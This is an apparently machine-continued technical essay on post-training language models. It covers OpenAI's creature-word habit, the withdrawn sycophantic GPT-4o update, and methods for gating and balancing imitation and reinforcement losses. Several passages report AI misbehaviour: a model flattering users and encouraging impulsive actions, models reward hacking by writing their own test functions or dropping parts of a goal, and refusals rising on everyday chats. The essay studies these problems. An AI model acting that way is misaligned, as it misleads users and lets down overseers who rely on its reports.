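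OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and removing its prompt made creature words less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

### The repairs

OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered training data that contained them. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company relied on an instruction in the Codex prompt. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the prompt included, twice, an instruction never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

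An instruction like this can suppress the habit only where the developer includes it, and it doesn't change the weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it. Filtering changes the training data, but a filter for creature words would miss a new habit if a reward for playfulness began to favour a different kind of joke.

### What the goblin account leaves open

This explanation comes from OpenAI, which reports no controlled retraining, such as repeating the run without the Nerdy reward. Creature words rose in parallel with and without the prompt, but another reward with a bias towards whimsical metaphors could also have caused this. OpenAI gives no absolute rates outside the Nerdy personality, and it doesn't separate the effect of shared weights from that of reused data.

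Outside evidence for the habit is stronger than outside evidence for its cause. The forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes LM Arena, a site where people compare models, which had published a chart of creature words in GPT models using traffic without the Codex instruction. The post also tested GPT-5.5 ten times on each of three prompts, one of which asked for a creature beginning with G, and found no goblins. It took this as evidence against an effect of training on human feedback, shortly before OpenAI published its explanation. But if a habit occurs in 1% of responses, ten samples will miss it about 90% of the time, and a one-word answer has no room for a metaphor. One commenter, who had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour and then praised the joke, got goblins or tiny hats in every other turn.

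Training on a learned reward model can create tics of this kind. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a policy trained only on such a reward came to use the word "galactic" in almost all its stories, whatever the prompt. In the reasoning before the stories, the share of traces that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. In clinical counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

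### The GPT-4o update

A year before the goblin investigation, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model, released between 24 and 25 April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm. The next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

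OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

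A primary reward can lose influence this way even if nobody lowers its weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user describes a risky business plan and the primary reward scores a candid reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one. Adding a feedback reward that favours flattery by 0.5, with a weight of 0.4, reduces the candid reply's lead to 0.1. A second change that also shifts the balance by 0.2 would pass a test on its own too, because the candid reply would still lead. With both changes, the flattering reply leads by 0.1, and training begins to favour it. OpenAI published no weights. It called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model with each change removed in turn. The other changes may also have acted through the data instead of the reward.

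### Why the tests passed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the update based on the A/B results and later called this the wrong decision.

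The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because they measured some of the same things the reward did. Their metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to get approval should do well on a measure of approval, whether it is useful or just agreeable. Catching the problem required a measure that flattery couldn't improve, such as whether the model still points out flaws in a plan the user is proud of.

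Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and said it would treat personality, deception and reliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also gave more weight to hands-on testing, planned an optional early test phase for some releases and promised to announce smaller updates along with their known limitations. It planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), preliminary measurements on real traffic showed that sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paid users with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o.

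The first post also promised users a choice of several default personalities, and training for a feature of this kind later produced the goblins.

### A welcome kind of spread

Behaviour that the developer wants can also spread beyond its reward. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tested this at OpenAI by comparing two models trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. Both accounts above lack this kind of comparison. They trained one model only on OpenAI's standard reinforcement-learning data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with realistic invented conversations in twelve domains, such as medicine, law and engineering. Each conversation called for one of fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks, and had its own criteria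 for a good response.

On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The model also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered topics including deception, reward hacking and health. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant.

To test how far the effect could spread, Jagadeesh and colleagues used only health conversations for the 5%. That model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On impossible coding tasks, where a model can succeed only by cheating, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. In another control, they kept the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. None of ten representative evaluations then improved significantly, while the trait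 reward had improved seven, so the conversations alone don't explain the gains.

Refusals explain some of the gains. The refusal rate on the alignment evaluations rose from 13.2% to 23.9%, which can raise a safety score even if the answers are no better. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases where neither model refused, scores still rose on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 measured the trained traits directly. On the other 13, the average gain was about 0.06, and the scores for avoiding scheming and avoiding deception in the model's reasoning hardly changed.

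The caution also spread to everyday chats, where refusals increased from 1.5% to 2.7%. Instruction following did not get worse, at 17.6% compared with 16.4% for the baseline, a difference well within the margin of error. The evidence comes from one developer's models, and many of the evaluations are internal, so outside researchers can't easily repeat the whole experiment.

### Where the reward applies and where the behaviour appears

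A condition on a reward limits which rollouts can earn it, but the resulting change in the weights can affect the model's behaviour on other prompts too. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward under one prompt, and creature words increased under others. A reward for good behaviour in health conversations reduced cheating on code. With the brevity reward gated on correctness, the smaller model also became briefer on problems it got wrong.

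How far a behaviour spreads can depend on the prompt used in training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned small models on demonstrations that mentioned goblins, each with a single system prompt, and then tested them with others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others. When it was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the behaviour spread much less, and the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher under the training prompt than under the others.

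They explain this with a default persona, the way a model behaves without special instructions. This persona also influences the model's behaviour in other roles. If the training prompt puts the model close to this default, training changes behaviour in many contexts. They measured closeness by comparing the model's internal activations under each prompt before fine-tuning. Across fifteen training prompts and four behaviours, the trained behaviour spread less when the prompt was further from the default, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

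This result makes the spread of goblins in ChatGPT harder to explain, because a nerdy prompt was one that kept the habit fairly contained. Reusing rollouts as demonstrations may therefore have mattered more than shared weights alone. ChatGPT's models had also been through much more training, and earlier training can change how far a habit spreads. When Zhao and colleagues first trained the model to give its default responses to ordinary web text under the nerdy prompt, the gap for goblins fell to 51.3 points. For reward hacking, the same step reduced the gap from 18.5 points to about zero.

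A developer can try to confine a behaviour by penalising changes outside the condition. Zhao and colleagues add a KL penalty that applies only under the default prompt:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta; s_{\text{train}}) + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\text{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $s_{\text{train}}$ is the training prompt and $s_0$ is the default prompt. GRPO's usual penalty for drift applies under the training prompt, so it also limits the change the developer wants there. With the new penalty, goblin mentions outside the helpful-assistant prompt fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under that prompt rose slightly to 61.0%.

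Zhao and colleagues also tried a version of the penalty with GRPO, on coding problems where the model could cheat by supplying its own test function. Without the penalty, a model trained under an ordinary programming prompt cheated in 49.8% of responses under that prompt and 53.6% under one that explicitly forbade cheating. With the penalty, the model cheated in at most 0.2% of responses under each of the four test prompts. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2% with the penalty, 45.4% with ordinary GRPO and 38.0% before training.

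In that experiment, however, the penalty removed the behaviour under the training prompt too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can reinforce cheating only if the policy samples it, and the penalty makes that rare, whereas demonstrations teach a behaviour directly. Removing the behaviour everywhere is ideal when the behaviour is cheating, but could be a problem when it is a personality that users have chosen. A developer who uses the penalty with a style reward should measure the style both with and without the chosen prompt.

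## Several losses on one example

The KL penalty that stopped goblins from spreading applied only under the default prompt, which makes it a gated loss. A developer can put several such losses on the same example. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the total is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_k g_k(x,y)\,\lambda_k\,L_k(\theta;x,y)$$

Here $L_k$ is one loss, $\lambda_k$ is its weight, and $g_k$ is a gate that scales the loss by a value from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). Gating a reward changes a rollout's score, while gating a loss changes how much that loss contributes to the gradient.

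| Loss | Formula | A typical gate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | $-A(x,y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ | The policy wrote $y$ itself |
| Imitation of a reference answer $y^*$ | $-\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ | The policy's own attempts all failed |
| Preference | DPO loss on a pair of responses | Both responses obey the user |
| Penalty for drift | KL divergence from the reference model | The prompt is an ordinary one |

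A gate can also act on token types, like the mask that keeps a style loss off a tool call.

### Why summed rewards share one direction

In the policy-gradient formula that Shen and colleagues derive, a single rollout contributes one number times one vector. The vector is $s(y)=\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, which depends on the response but not on its reward. If the reward has several terms with advantages $A_k$ and weights $w_k$, the rollout's contribution is

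$$\sum_k w_k A_k\,s(y) = \Big(\sum_k w_k A_k\Big)\,s(y)$$

On one rollout, each reward term's gradient is a multiple of $s(y)$, so any two nonzero gradients point in either the same direction or opposite directions (a cosine of 1 or −1). If instruction following has a coefficient of −1 and style has a coefficient of 0.6, they partly cancel, and the sum is $-0.4\,s(y)$, a smaller step in the direction that instruction following alone would have taken.

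Separate losses on one example can use different vectors. A reference answer has its own vector $s(y^*)$, and a preference loss uses the difference between two responses' vectors. A token mask splits $s(y)$ into a part for the prose and a part for the tool call, which then get different multipliers.

The proof applies to a single rollout. Over a group, each reward term's gradient is a sum of the vectors $s(y_i)$ weighted by that term's advantages, so the gradients usually differ in direction. Clipping can make them differ even on one rollout. *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (2025) writes clipping as a weight on each token's gradient that can drop to zero. Whether a token is clipped depends on the sign of its advantage, so two reward terms with opposite signs can train different tokens if each has its own clipped loss. Clipping the combined advantage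 avoids this.

### A worked example with three responses

Suppose the policy can give only three responses to a prompt. Response a obeys the user, b is stylish but disobeys, and c is neither stylish nor obedient. Their probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The policy computes these probabilities from three scores called logits. The gradient of $\log\pi(y)$ with respect to the logits is a vector with 1 for response y and 0 for the other two, minus the vector of probabilities.

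The policy samples b, which gets an advantage of −1 for disobeying. The training data also contain a as a reference answer, and a style judge prefers b to a. For the preference loss, let $\beta$ be 1 and let the policy still equal the reference model, which makes the multiplier on the difference 0.5. The losses then push the logits as follows:

| Loss | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient on b, advantage −1 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
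| Imitation of a | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Style preference for b over a | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The policy gradient and imitation have a cosine of 0.77. They push a and b in the same direction but c in opposite directions. The policy gradient lowers b, which raises everything else, and about a third of the probability that b loses goes to c. Imitation lowers both b and c, because the reference answer is what the policy should have written. The style loss has a cosine of −0.92 with the policy gradient and −0.96 with imitation.

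The sum still moves the policy from b to a. Gating the style loss on obedience switches it off here, since b disobeys, and the sum becomes (1, −1, 0), which has the same direction but is twice as long. The policy gradient contributes $-s(b)$ and imitation contributes $s(a)$, so together they give $s(a)-s(b)$, while the style loss gives $-0.5\,(s(a)-s(b))$. In any network, then, the ungated style loss would halve this update at a weight of 1, cancel it at 2 and reverse it at 3. The individual cosines, however, change when we measure them on a real network's weights instead of on three logits.

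A smaller weight can still stall training later, because the multiplier on the preference loss's gradient rises from 0.5 towards 1 as the policy moves away from b. At a weight of 1.5, training repeatedly on these three losses would stop making progress once the odds of a against b had doubled from 0.6 to 1.2.

The gate doesn't remove every conflict either. Suppose a fourth response, d, is both stylish and obedient. A style preference for d over a would pass the gate, but imitating a would still work against that preference, because imitation lowers the probability of every response except the reference. The better fix is to use d as the reference answer.

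### How gates go wrong

A gate with a threshold can switch between losses even when the policy hasn't changed. Suppose training imitates the reference answer only if all eight rollouts fail, and otherwise uses the policy gradient. If the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time, all eight fail with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%, so the prompt will by chance get imitation on some visits and reinforcement on others. To reduce this switching, a developer can average the success rate over several visits, or use one threshold to open the gate and a different one to close it.

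Gates also change the weights that a developer thinks are fixed. A loss with a pass-or-fail gate has an average gradient of

$$\lambda_k\;\Pr(g_k=1)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla L_k \mid g_k=1\big]$$

If the gate is open for half the examples early in training and for 5% later, the loss's share falls tenfold while $\lambda_k$ stays the same. The developer may want this, but a log that records only $\lambda_k$ won't show the drop.

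This formula no longer includes the probability if the training program averages a loss over its active examples instead of the whole batch. Suppose the gate is open for two of 64 examples. Each of the two has a weight of 1/64 if the program divides by the batch size, but 1/2 if it divides by the number of active examples. Averaging over active examples keeps the loss's total weight steady, but one noisy example can supply half the loss's gradient. The result can also depend on how the active examples are split across machines. If one machine has a single active example and another has 31, and the program averages the loss on each machine before averaging the two results, the single example counts 31 times as much as any other. A program that divides by the number of active examples also needs a rule for batches with none.

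Several gates can be open on the same example. Suppose an imitation loss applies if at most one of eight rollouts succeeds, and a style loss applies if at least one does. Prompts with exactly one success get both. If the reference answers are curt and the style loss penalizes curtness, the losses oppose each other on only those prompts, and an average over the batch may hide the conflict. Counting how often each combination of gates occurs would show the overlap and any examples that no loss covers.

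The last fault occurs when a gate depends on the policy's own weights. The product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta(g_k L_k) = g_k\nabla_\theta L_k + L_k\nabla_\theta g_k$$

The second term lets training reduce the total by shrinking the gate instead of improving the response. Suppose a token has probability $p$ and its imitation loss is gated by the weight $p(1-p)$, which is small when $p$ is near 0 or 1. With the weight held constant, the derivative with respect to $p$ is $-(1-p)$, so training raises $p$. If training differentiates the weight as well, the derivative becomes $-(1-p)-(1-2p)\ln p$. At $p=0.1$ this is about +0.94, so training makes the demonstrated token less likely. The same happens whenever $p$ is below about 0.24. Stopping gradients from flowing through the gate prevents this reversal.

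### Switching between imitation and reinforcement

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that imitation and reinforcement have complementary weaknesses. Reinforcement learning gets no useful signal when no rollout is correct, while imitation suppresses exploration once the policy is better than its demonstrations. Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), from *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), chooses between the two for each prompt. It samples eight rollouts and calculates the share $P$ that are correct. If $P$ is above a threshold $\gamma$, HPT applies only the reinforcement loss. Otherwise, it trains the model only to imitate a reference solution.

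They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with $\gamma=0$, so a single correct rollout was enough for reinforcement. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and on two science benchmarks. LUFFY adds another model's solutions to the policy's rollouts, and SRFT is a hybrid method described below.

| Training | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.3 | 29.6 |
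| Imitation | 44.5 | 46.4 |
| GRPO | 43.1 | 58.8 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 46.5 | 49.3 |
| SRFT | 44.2 | 58.7 |
| LUFFY | 49.8 | 60.1 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 62.3 |

On 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, HPT solved 58 that GRPO missed, and GRPO solved 15 that HPT missed. HPT's lead was largest on the hardest problems, where groups with no correct rollout are most common. On AIME 2025, however, plain imitation scored slightly higher than HPT (22.8% versus 21.9%).

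With a 1.5B model, raising the imitation threshold from 0 to 1/8 lowered average accuracy from 41.9 to 38.7, and a threshold of 2/8 gave 39.0. One success in eight already gives GRPO a usable signal, so imitating at that point replaces the policy's own solution with someone else's. But the best threshold depends on the model, and Lv and colleagues used 2/8 for a Llama model that rarely solved anything at first. They report that imitation made up most of the updates early on and then fell to a small share, later for the 1.5B model than for the 7B model, so the effective weights of the losses changed with the policy's progress without a schedule.

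Lv and colleagues also argue that imitation and reinforcement have no intrinsic conflict, because both follow from one objective:

$$\mathcal{J}_\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \mu\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{demo}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The distribution $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ produced the demonstrations. Differentiating the expected reward gives the policy gradient, and differentiating the KL term gives the imitation gradient. But any two losses can be added together, even if their gradients oppose each other. Suppose the verifier in the three-response example passes b, so that b gets an advantage of +1. The policy gradient becomes (−0.3, 0.5, −0.2), and its cosine with the gradient for imitating a is −0.77. The sum of the two gradients, (0.4, 0, −0.4), is still a sensible update, so a negative cosine alone doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

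HPT avoids such conflicts within a prompt by never using both losses on it, but the losses on different prompts in a batch can still conflict. A prompt that the policy solves in all eight attempts gets no gradient from either loss.

### Using both losses in every step

SRFT (2025) trains with imitation and reinforcement at the same time. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), its loss has four terms: imitation of demonstrations, reinforcement on demonstrations, reinforcement on the policy's successful rollouts, and reinforcement on its failed rollouts. The policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible tokens, sets the weight of every term except the last.

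SRFT standardises the rewards of demonstrations and rollouts together, which helps on hard prompts. If four rollouts all fail, standardising their rewards alone gives each an advantage of zero. With one correct demonstration included, the demonstration gets an advantage of 1.79 and each failure gets −0.45.

CHORD (2025) uses a global weight $\mu$ and the token weight $p(1-p)$ from the example of a leaking gate:

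$$L = (1-\mu)\,L_{\text{GRPO}} + \mu\,L_{\text{imitation}}$$

CHORD changes $\mu$ on a schedule. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, calculate it from the training data instead. They treat each loss's gradient as a noisy measurement and look for the mixture closest to a target, in which imitation has a share $\alpha$. If the noise in the two gradients is independent, the expected squared error is

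$$(\mu-\alpha)^2\Delta^2 + \mu^2\sigma_s^2 + (1-\mu)^2\sigma_r^2$$

where $\Delta^2$ is the squared distance between the two true gradients, and $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_r^2$ are the noise variances for imitation and reinforcement. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\mu^* = \frac{\alpha\Delta^2+\sigma_r^2}{\Delta^2+\sigma_s^2+\sigma_r^2}$$

With $\alpha=0.3$ and $\Delta^2=\sigma_s^2=1$, $\mu^*$ is 0.72 when the reinforcement gradient is noisy ($\sigma_r^2=4$) and 0.32 when $\sigma_r^2$ falls to 0.5. Imitation therefore dominates while the rewards are unreliable. As the gradients grow further apart, $\mu^*$ approaches $\alpha$, the value the developer chose.

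Full gradients for both losses at every step would take a lot of compute, so Hu and colleagues estimate the three quantities from advantages and token probabilities. The estimates correlated with the true values at 0.76 to 0.84. To prevent jumps, the method averages $\mu$ over time, blends it with a fixed schedule and caps its change at 0.01 per update. It also adjusts the target $\alpha$ according to how far the policy has drifted, with a hysteresis band so that small fluctuations don't switch the adjustment back and forth. Doubling the cap to 0.02 increased the share of large jumps from 3% to 8%, and removing the cap lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

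Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each method and tested it on AMC problems. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Method | AMC accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 52.1% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 58.4% |
| SRFT | 61.8% |
| Fixed mixture | 62.1% |
| CHORD | 62.5% |
| HPT | 63.4% |
| GAC without token weights | 65.8% |
| GAC | 67.2% |

In this comparison, a fixed mixture did nearly as well as the more elaborate 2025 methods. SRFT trailed HPT on AMC by only 1.6 points here, but by 13.5 points in Lv and colleagues' comparison, which used their own version of SRFT. The models and data also differed, so neither gap reliably measures the method.

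GAC's lead over HPT was 2.2 points on a 1.5B model and 3.3 on a 14B model. All the training used rewards that a program could verify. With a learned reward model, the main error may be a consistent bias instead of noise, and the formula for $\mu^*$ is then no longer justified, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. GAC also chooses one weight for the whole batch, so it can't switch off a style loss only on the examples where that loss is wrong.

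### Measuring gradient conflict

The usual test for conflict between two losses is the cosine between their gradients. *GTA* (2025), which trains language models to classify text, calculates it for the imitation and reinforcement losses and keeps only the reinforcement loss if the cosine is negative. In the three-response example with the correct verifier, the cosine is 0.77 and both losses stay. If the verifier wrongly passes b, the cosine is −0.77, so the rule discards the reference answer and trains only on the verifier's mistaken reward.

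Noise makes the cosine between two losses' gradients hard to interpret. Suppose the true cosine is −0.5, and sampling adds independent noise to each gradient that is three times as long as the gradient itself. The measured cosine will then be around −0.05, and its sign can easily change between batches. A value near zero may mean that the losses are unrelated or that the batch is too small. A single cosine for the whole network can also miss a conflict if the gradients agree in some layers and oppose each other in others.

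The test needs a separate backward pass for each loss and has to store each gradient. For a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, every gradient takes 14 gigabytes. The squared distance in GAC takes fewer resources to estimate, but it measures something slightly different, because two gradients that point the same way are far apart if one is much longer than the other.

### Two classical remedies

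PCGrad and MGDA are general methods for training one network on several tasks. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) sets out their rules side by side. PCGrad (2020) checks each pair of gradients. If $g_i$ and $g_j$ have a negative inner product, it removes from $g_i$ the part that points against $g_j$:

$$g_i' = g_i - \frac{\langle g_i,g_j\rangle}{\|g_j\|^2}\,g_j$$

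It does the same for $g_j$, using the original $g_i$, and then averages the results. With more than two losses, it applies the projections one after another, usually in random order.

We can try PCGrad on imitation of a, (0.7, −0.5, −0.2), and the style preference for b, (−0.5, 0.5, 0). The projected updates are about (0.10, 0.10, −0.20) and (0.04, 0.12, −0.15), which average (0.07, 0.11, −0.18). A small step in this direction improves both losses by taking probability from c, which neither loss rewards, but b gains nearly four times as much of it as a does. A plain average of the two original updates would raise a and slightly lower b. PCGrad treats the style loss as a legitimate goal, even though that loss rewards disobedience here.

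Lowering the weight on style hardly helps, because the length of $g_j$ cancels in the projection. Even with a weight of 0.01, the style loss stops imitation from raising a relative to b. For the same reason, a developer should keep the penalty for drift from the reference model out of the projection. Once the policy has moved away from that model, the penalty would block any further movement away, however small its coefficient.

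PCGrad is also a poor fit for reward terms on a single rollout, because their gradients lie on one line. It leaves the gradients unchanged if the terms have the same sign and reduces both to zero if the signs are opposite, even when one is much larger.

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for the shortest vector among the weighted averages of the gradients:

$$\min_{c}\Big\|\sum_k c_k g_k\Big\| \quad\text{with } c_k\ge 0,\ \sum_k c_k=1$$

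If this vector isn't zero, a small step against it lowers every loss. If it is zero, no direction lowers all the losses at once, and the algorithm stops. For imitation and style in the example, MGDA gives (0.03, 0.06, −0.09), which is almost the same direction as PCGrad but a much smaller step than the step for either loss alone. With the policy gradient included, weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 (the last for style) make the vector exactly zero, so MGDA makes no change and the policy keeps giving the disobedient response half the time.

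The shortest average also gives more weight to shorter gradients. If two gradients are perpendicular and one is ten times as long as the other, the shorter one gets 99% of the weight. A loss that is already almost minimized can therefore dominate the update.

Neither guarantee fully holds with a modern optimiser such as AdamW, which both Lv and colleagues and Hu and colleagues used. AdamW rescales each coordinate of the gradient after the projection, and the rescaled step can raise a loss that the original step would have lowered.

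### Versions for language models

Much of the recent work adapts these rules to preference training. To deal with MGDA's bias towards short gradients, *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) calculates the weights $c_k$ from gradients scaled by their losses, then applies those weights to the original gradients. A common alternative is to scale every gradient to the same length, but this treats a loss that has converged like one that hasn't.

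Another obstacle is that MGDA takes a number of operations proportional to $n^2d$, where $n$ is the number of losses and $d$ is the number of weights in the network. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) calls this prohibitive for large models and proposes PAMA, which solves a minimum-norm problem on the rewards instead of the gradients, according to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026).

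Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, start from CAGrad, a 2021 method that stays close to the average gradient. CAGrad searches within a fixed distance of that average for the update that most improves whichever loss would improve least. Their version, RACO, uses one DPO loss per objective and goes through these steps:

1. It computes each loss's gradient $g_k$ and the weighted sum $g_0=\sum_k w_k g_k$, where the developer chooses the weights.
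2. It solves for the coefficients $p_k$ that CAGrad would use to correct $g_0$.
3. It reduces any $p_k$ that exceeds $w_k$ to $w_k$.
4. It adds the corrected mixture to $g_0$, rescaled to a length of $c\,\|g_0\|$, where $c$ is below 1.

Chen and colleagues report that the correction in ordinary CAGrad can shift the update too far towards the objective the developer cares about less. The clipping in step 3 addresses this. Suppose the developer's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and CAGrad's coefficients are 0.3 and 0.7. Clipping changes the coefficients to 0.3 and 0.2, so the minor objective's share of the correction falls from 70% to 40%. That is still twice its assigned weight, because step 4 restores the correction's length.

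Chen and colleagues report that RACO achieves better trade-offs than earlier methods without reward models, on summarisation and safety tasks with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Their convergence theorem shows that any point where the training settles is a critical point of the weighted loss $\sum_k w_k L_k$, where the gradient is zero. Ordinary training on the weighted sum settles at points of the same kind. RACO can take a better path to a better critical point, but if two objectives are incompatible, the developer's weights still determine the trade-off between them.

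*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* describes multi-task gradient methods as largely untested in reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues tested two of them on the imitation and GRPO losses. On AMC, CAGrad reached 61.7% and Nash-MTL, which treats the choice of update as a bargain between the losses, reached 61.9%, compared with 62.1% for the fixed mixture. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so the extra backward pass gave no measurable benefit, even though Hu and colleagues had tuned the settings of both methods.

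### Separate batches, stages and models

A simpler idea is never to use two conflicting losses in the same step. But alternating between them changes little if the steps are small. After one step on each loss with step size $\eta$, the weights are

$$\theta - \eta\,g_1(\theta) - \eta\,g_2\big(\theta-\eta\,g_1(\theta)\big) = \theta - \eta\,(g_1+g_2) + O(\eta^2)$$

which is the same as one step on the sum, apart from a small correction. Separate batches can still be convenient, for example because each loss can have its own batch size.

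Longer stages do make a difference, because the policy has time to change before the next loss applies. A later stage can undo what an earlier one taught, or start from a policy that the earlier one damaged. In Lv and colleagues' science results, GRPO scored 58.8 alone but 49.3 after a stage of imitation. The imitation stage seems to have narrowed what the policy could do outside mathematics, and later reinforcement learning didn't reverse this. In both comparisons above, models trained in stages were also less accurate on mathematics than models trained with the best methods that combined the losses.

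*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* describes two methods that separate the losses, one within an example and one within the network. TRAPO gives the policy the opening of an expert's solution, trains it to imitate that part with a limit on the gradient, and applies reinforcement learning to the policy's own continuation. BRIDGE confines imitation to a small set of added weights (LoRA) and starts it from the best weights that reinforcement learning has found.

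A developer can also train one model per objective and merge them afterwards. If all the models start from weights $\theta_0$, the merged weights are

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_k a_k(\theta_k-\theta_0)$$

A developer can change the coefficients $a_k$ without retraining, and so can try several balances between warmth and brevity in an afternoon. Merging avoids conflicting gradients during training, but the goals can still conflict. If one model has learned to move probability from b to a and another from a to b, averaging their changes mostly cancels them. Chen and colleagues note that early merging methods still needed a separate reward model for each objective. DeepSeek trained a final model to imitate its V4 specialists instead of averaging their weights.

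### When a conflicting loss is useful

All these remedies aim to reduce conflict, but Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* that losses on a shared model can restrain one another's reward hacking. They trained a 7B model to translate planning tasks from English into a formal language, so that a solver program can find a plan. The solver checks only the translation, so a model can earn reward by leaving out part of the goal, which makes the problem easier to solve but no longer the one the user described.

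One model plays three roles. The Actor writes the translation, the Judge predicts whether the solver will succeed, and the Editor repairs translations that fail. The roles share about 95% of their weights, and training uses the sum of their losses. The Actor's reward also includes 0.3 times the Judge's score. The table gives results on PlanBench, a benchmark of planning tasks.

| Training | Solved | Solved and faithful | Unfaithful share of solved |
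|---|---|---|---|
| Solver reward only | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Without the Judge | 44.1% | 29.4% | 33.3% |
| All three roles | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

Zhang and colleagues explain the idea with a theorem about small changes to the weights. It compares the most the Actor can gain, with separate models and with a shared model, from a change that doesn't make its translations more correct. With separate models, this maximum gain grows with the square root of the Actor's number of weights. With a shared model, the theorem counts only changes that leave the Judge and the Editor unaffected, so only the Actor's private weights can change. Those are about 1.67% of the total, which makes the maximum gain roughly eight times smaller.

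The theorem's assumptions are very strong. It excludes every change that affects the Judge or Editor at all, but training on a sum of losses accepts a change that harms one role if another gains more. It also assumes that the Judge's and Editor's gradients cover every direction in the shared weights. The main run had about 12,000 interactions with the solver, so with one gradient per role for each interaction, the gradients could cover at most tens of thousands of directions out of billions. Zhang and colleagues give a second version of the bound that counts the uncovered directions. With that many uncovered, this version comes close to the bound for separate models.

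The experiments also don't isolate the effect of sharing weights. Without the Judge, the Actor and the Editor still shared their weights, yet a third of the solved translations were unfaithful. The Judge clearly matters, but its effect could come through the Actor's reward rather than the shared weights. Three separate 7B models scored 0% on the benchmark's hardest-to-guess domain, where the shared model scored 71.0%. Those separate models failed to learn the task, so their score is weak evidence about whether they would have hacked the reward. A better test would train the Judge on the shared weights without adding its score to the Actor's reward.

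Even so, the argument is a reason to be cautious about removing conflicts automatically. Suppose the Actor has learned to drop part of the goal, and the Judge's loss would push the shared weights back towards complete translations. That change would lower the Actor's reward, so the two gradients conflict, and PCGrad would remove the part of the Judge's gradient that corrects the fault.
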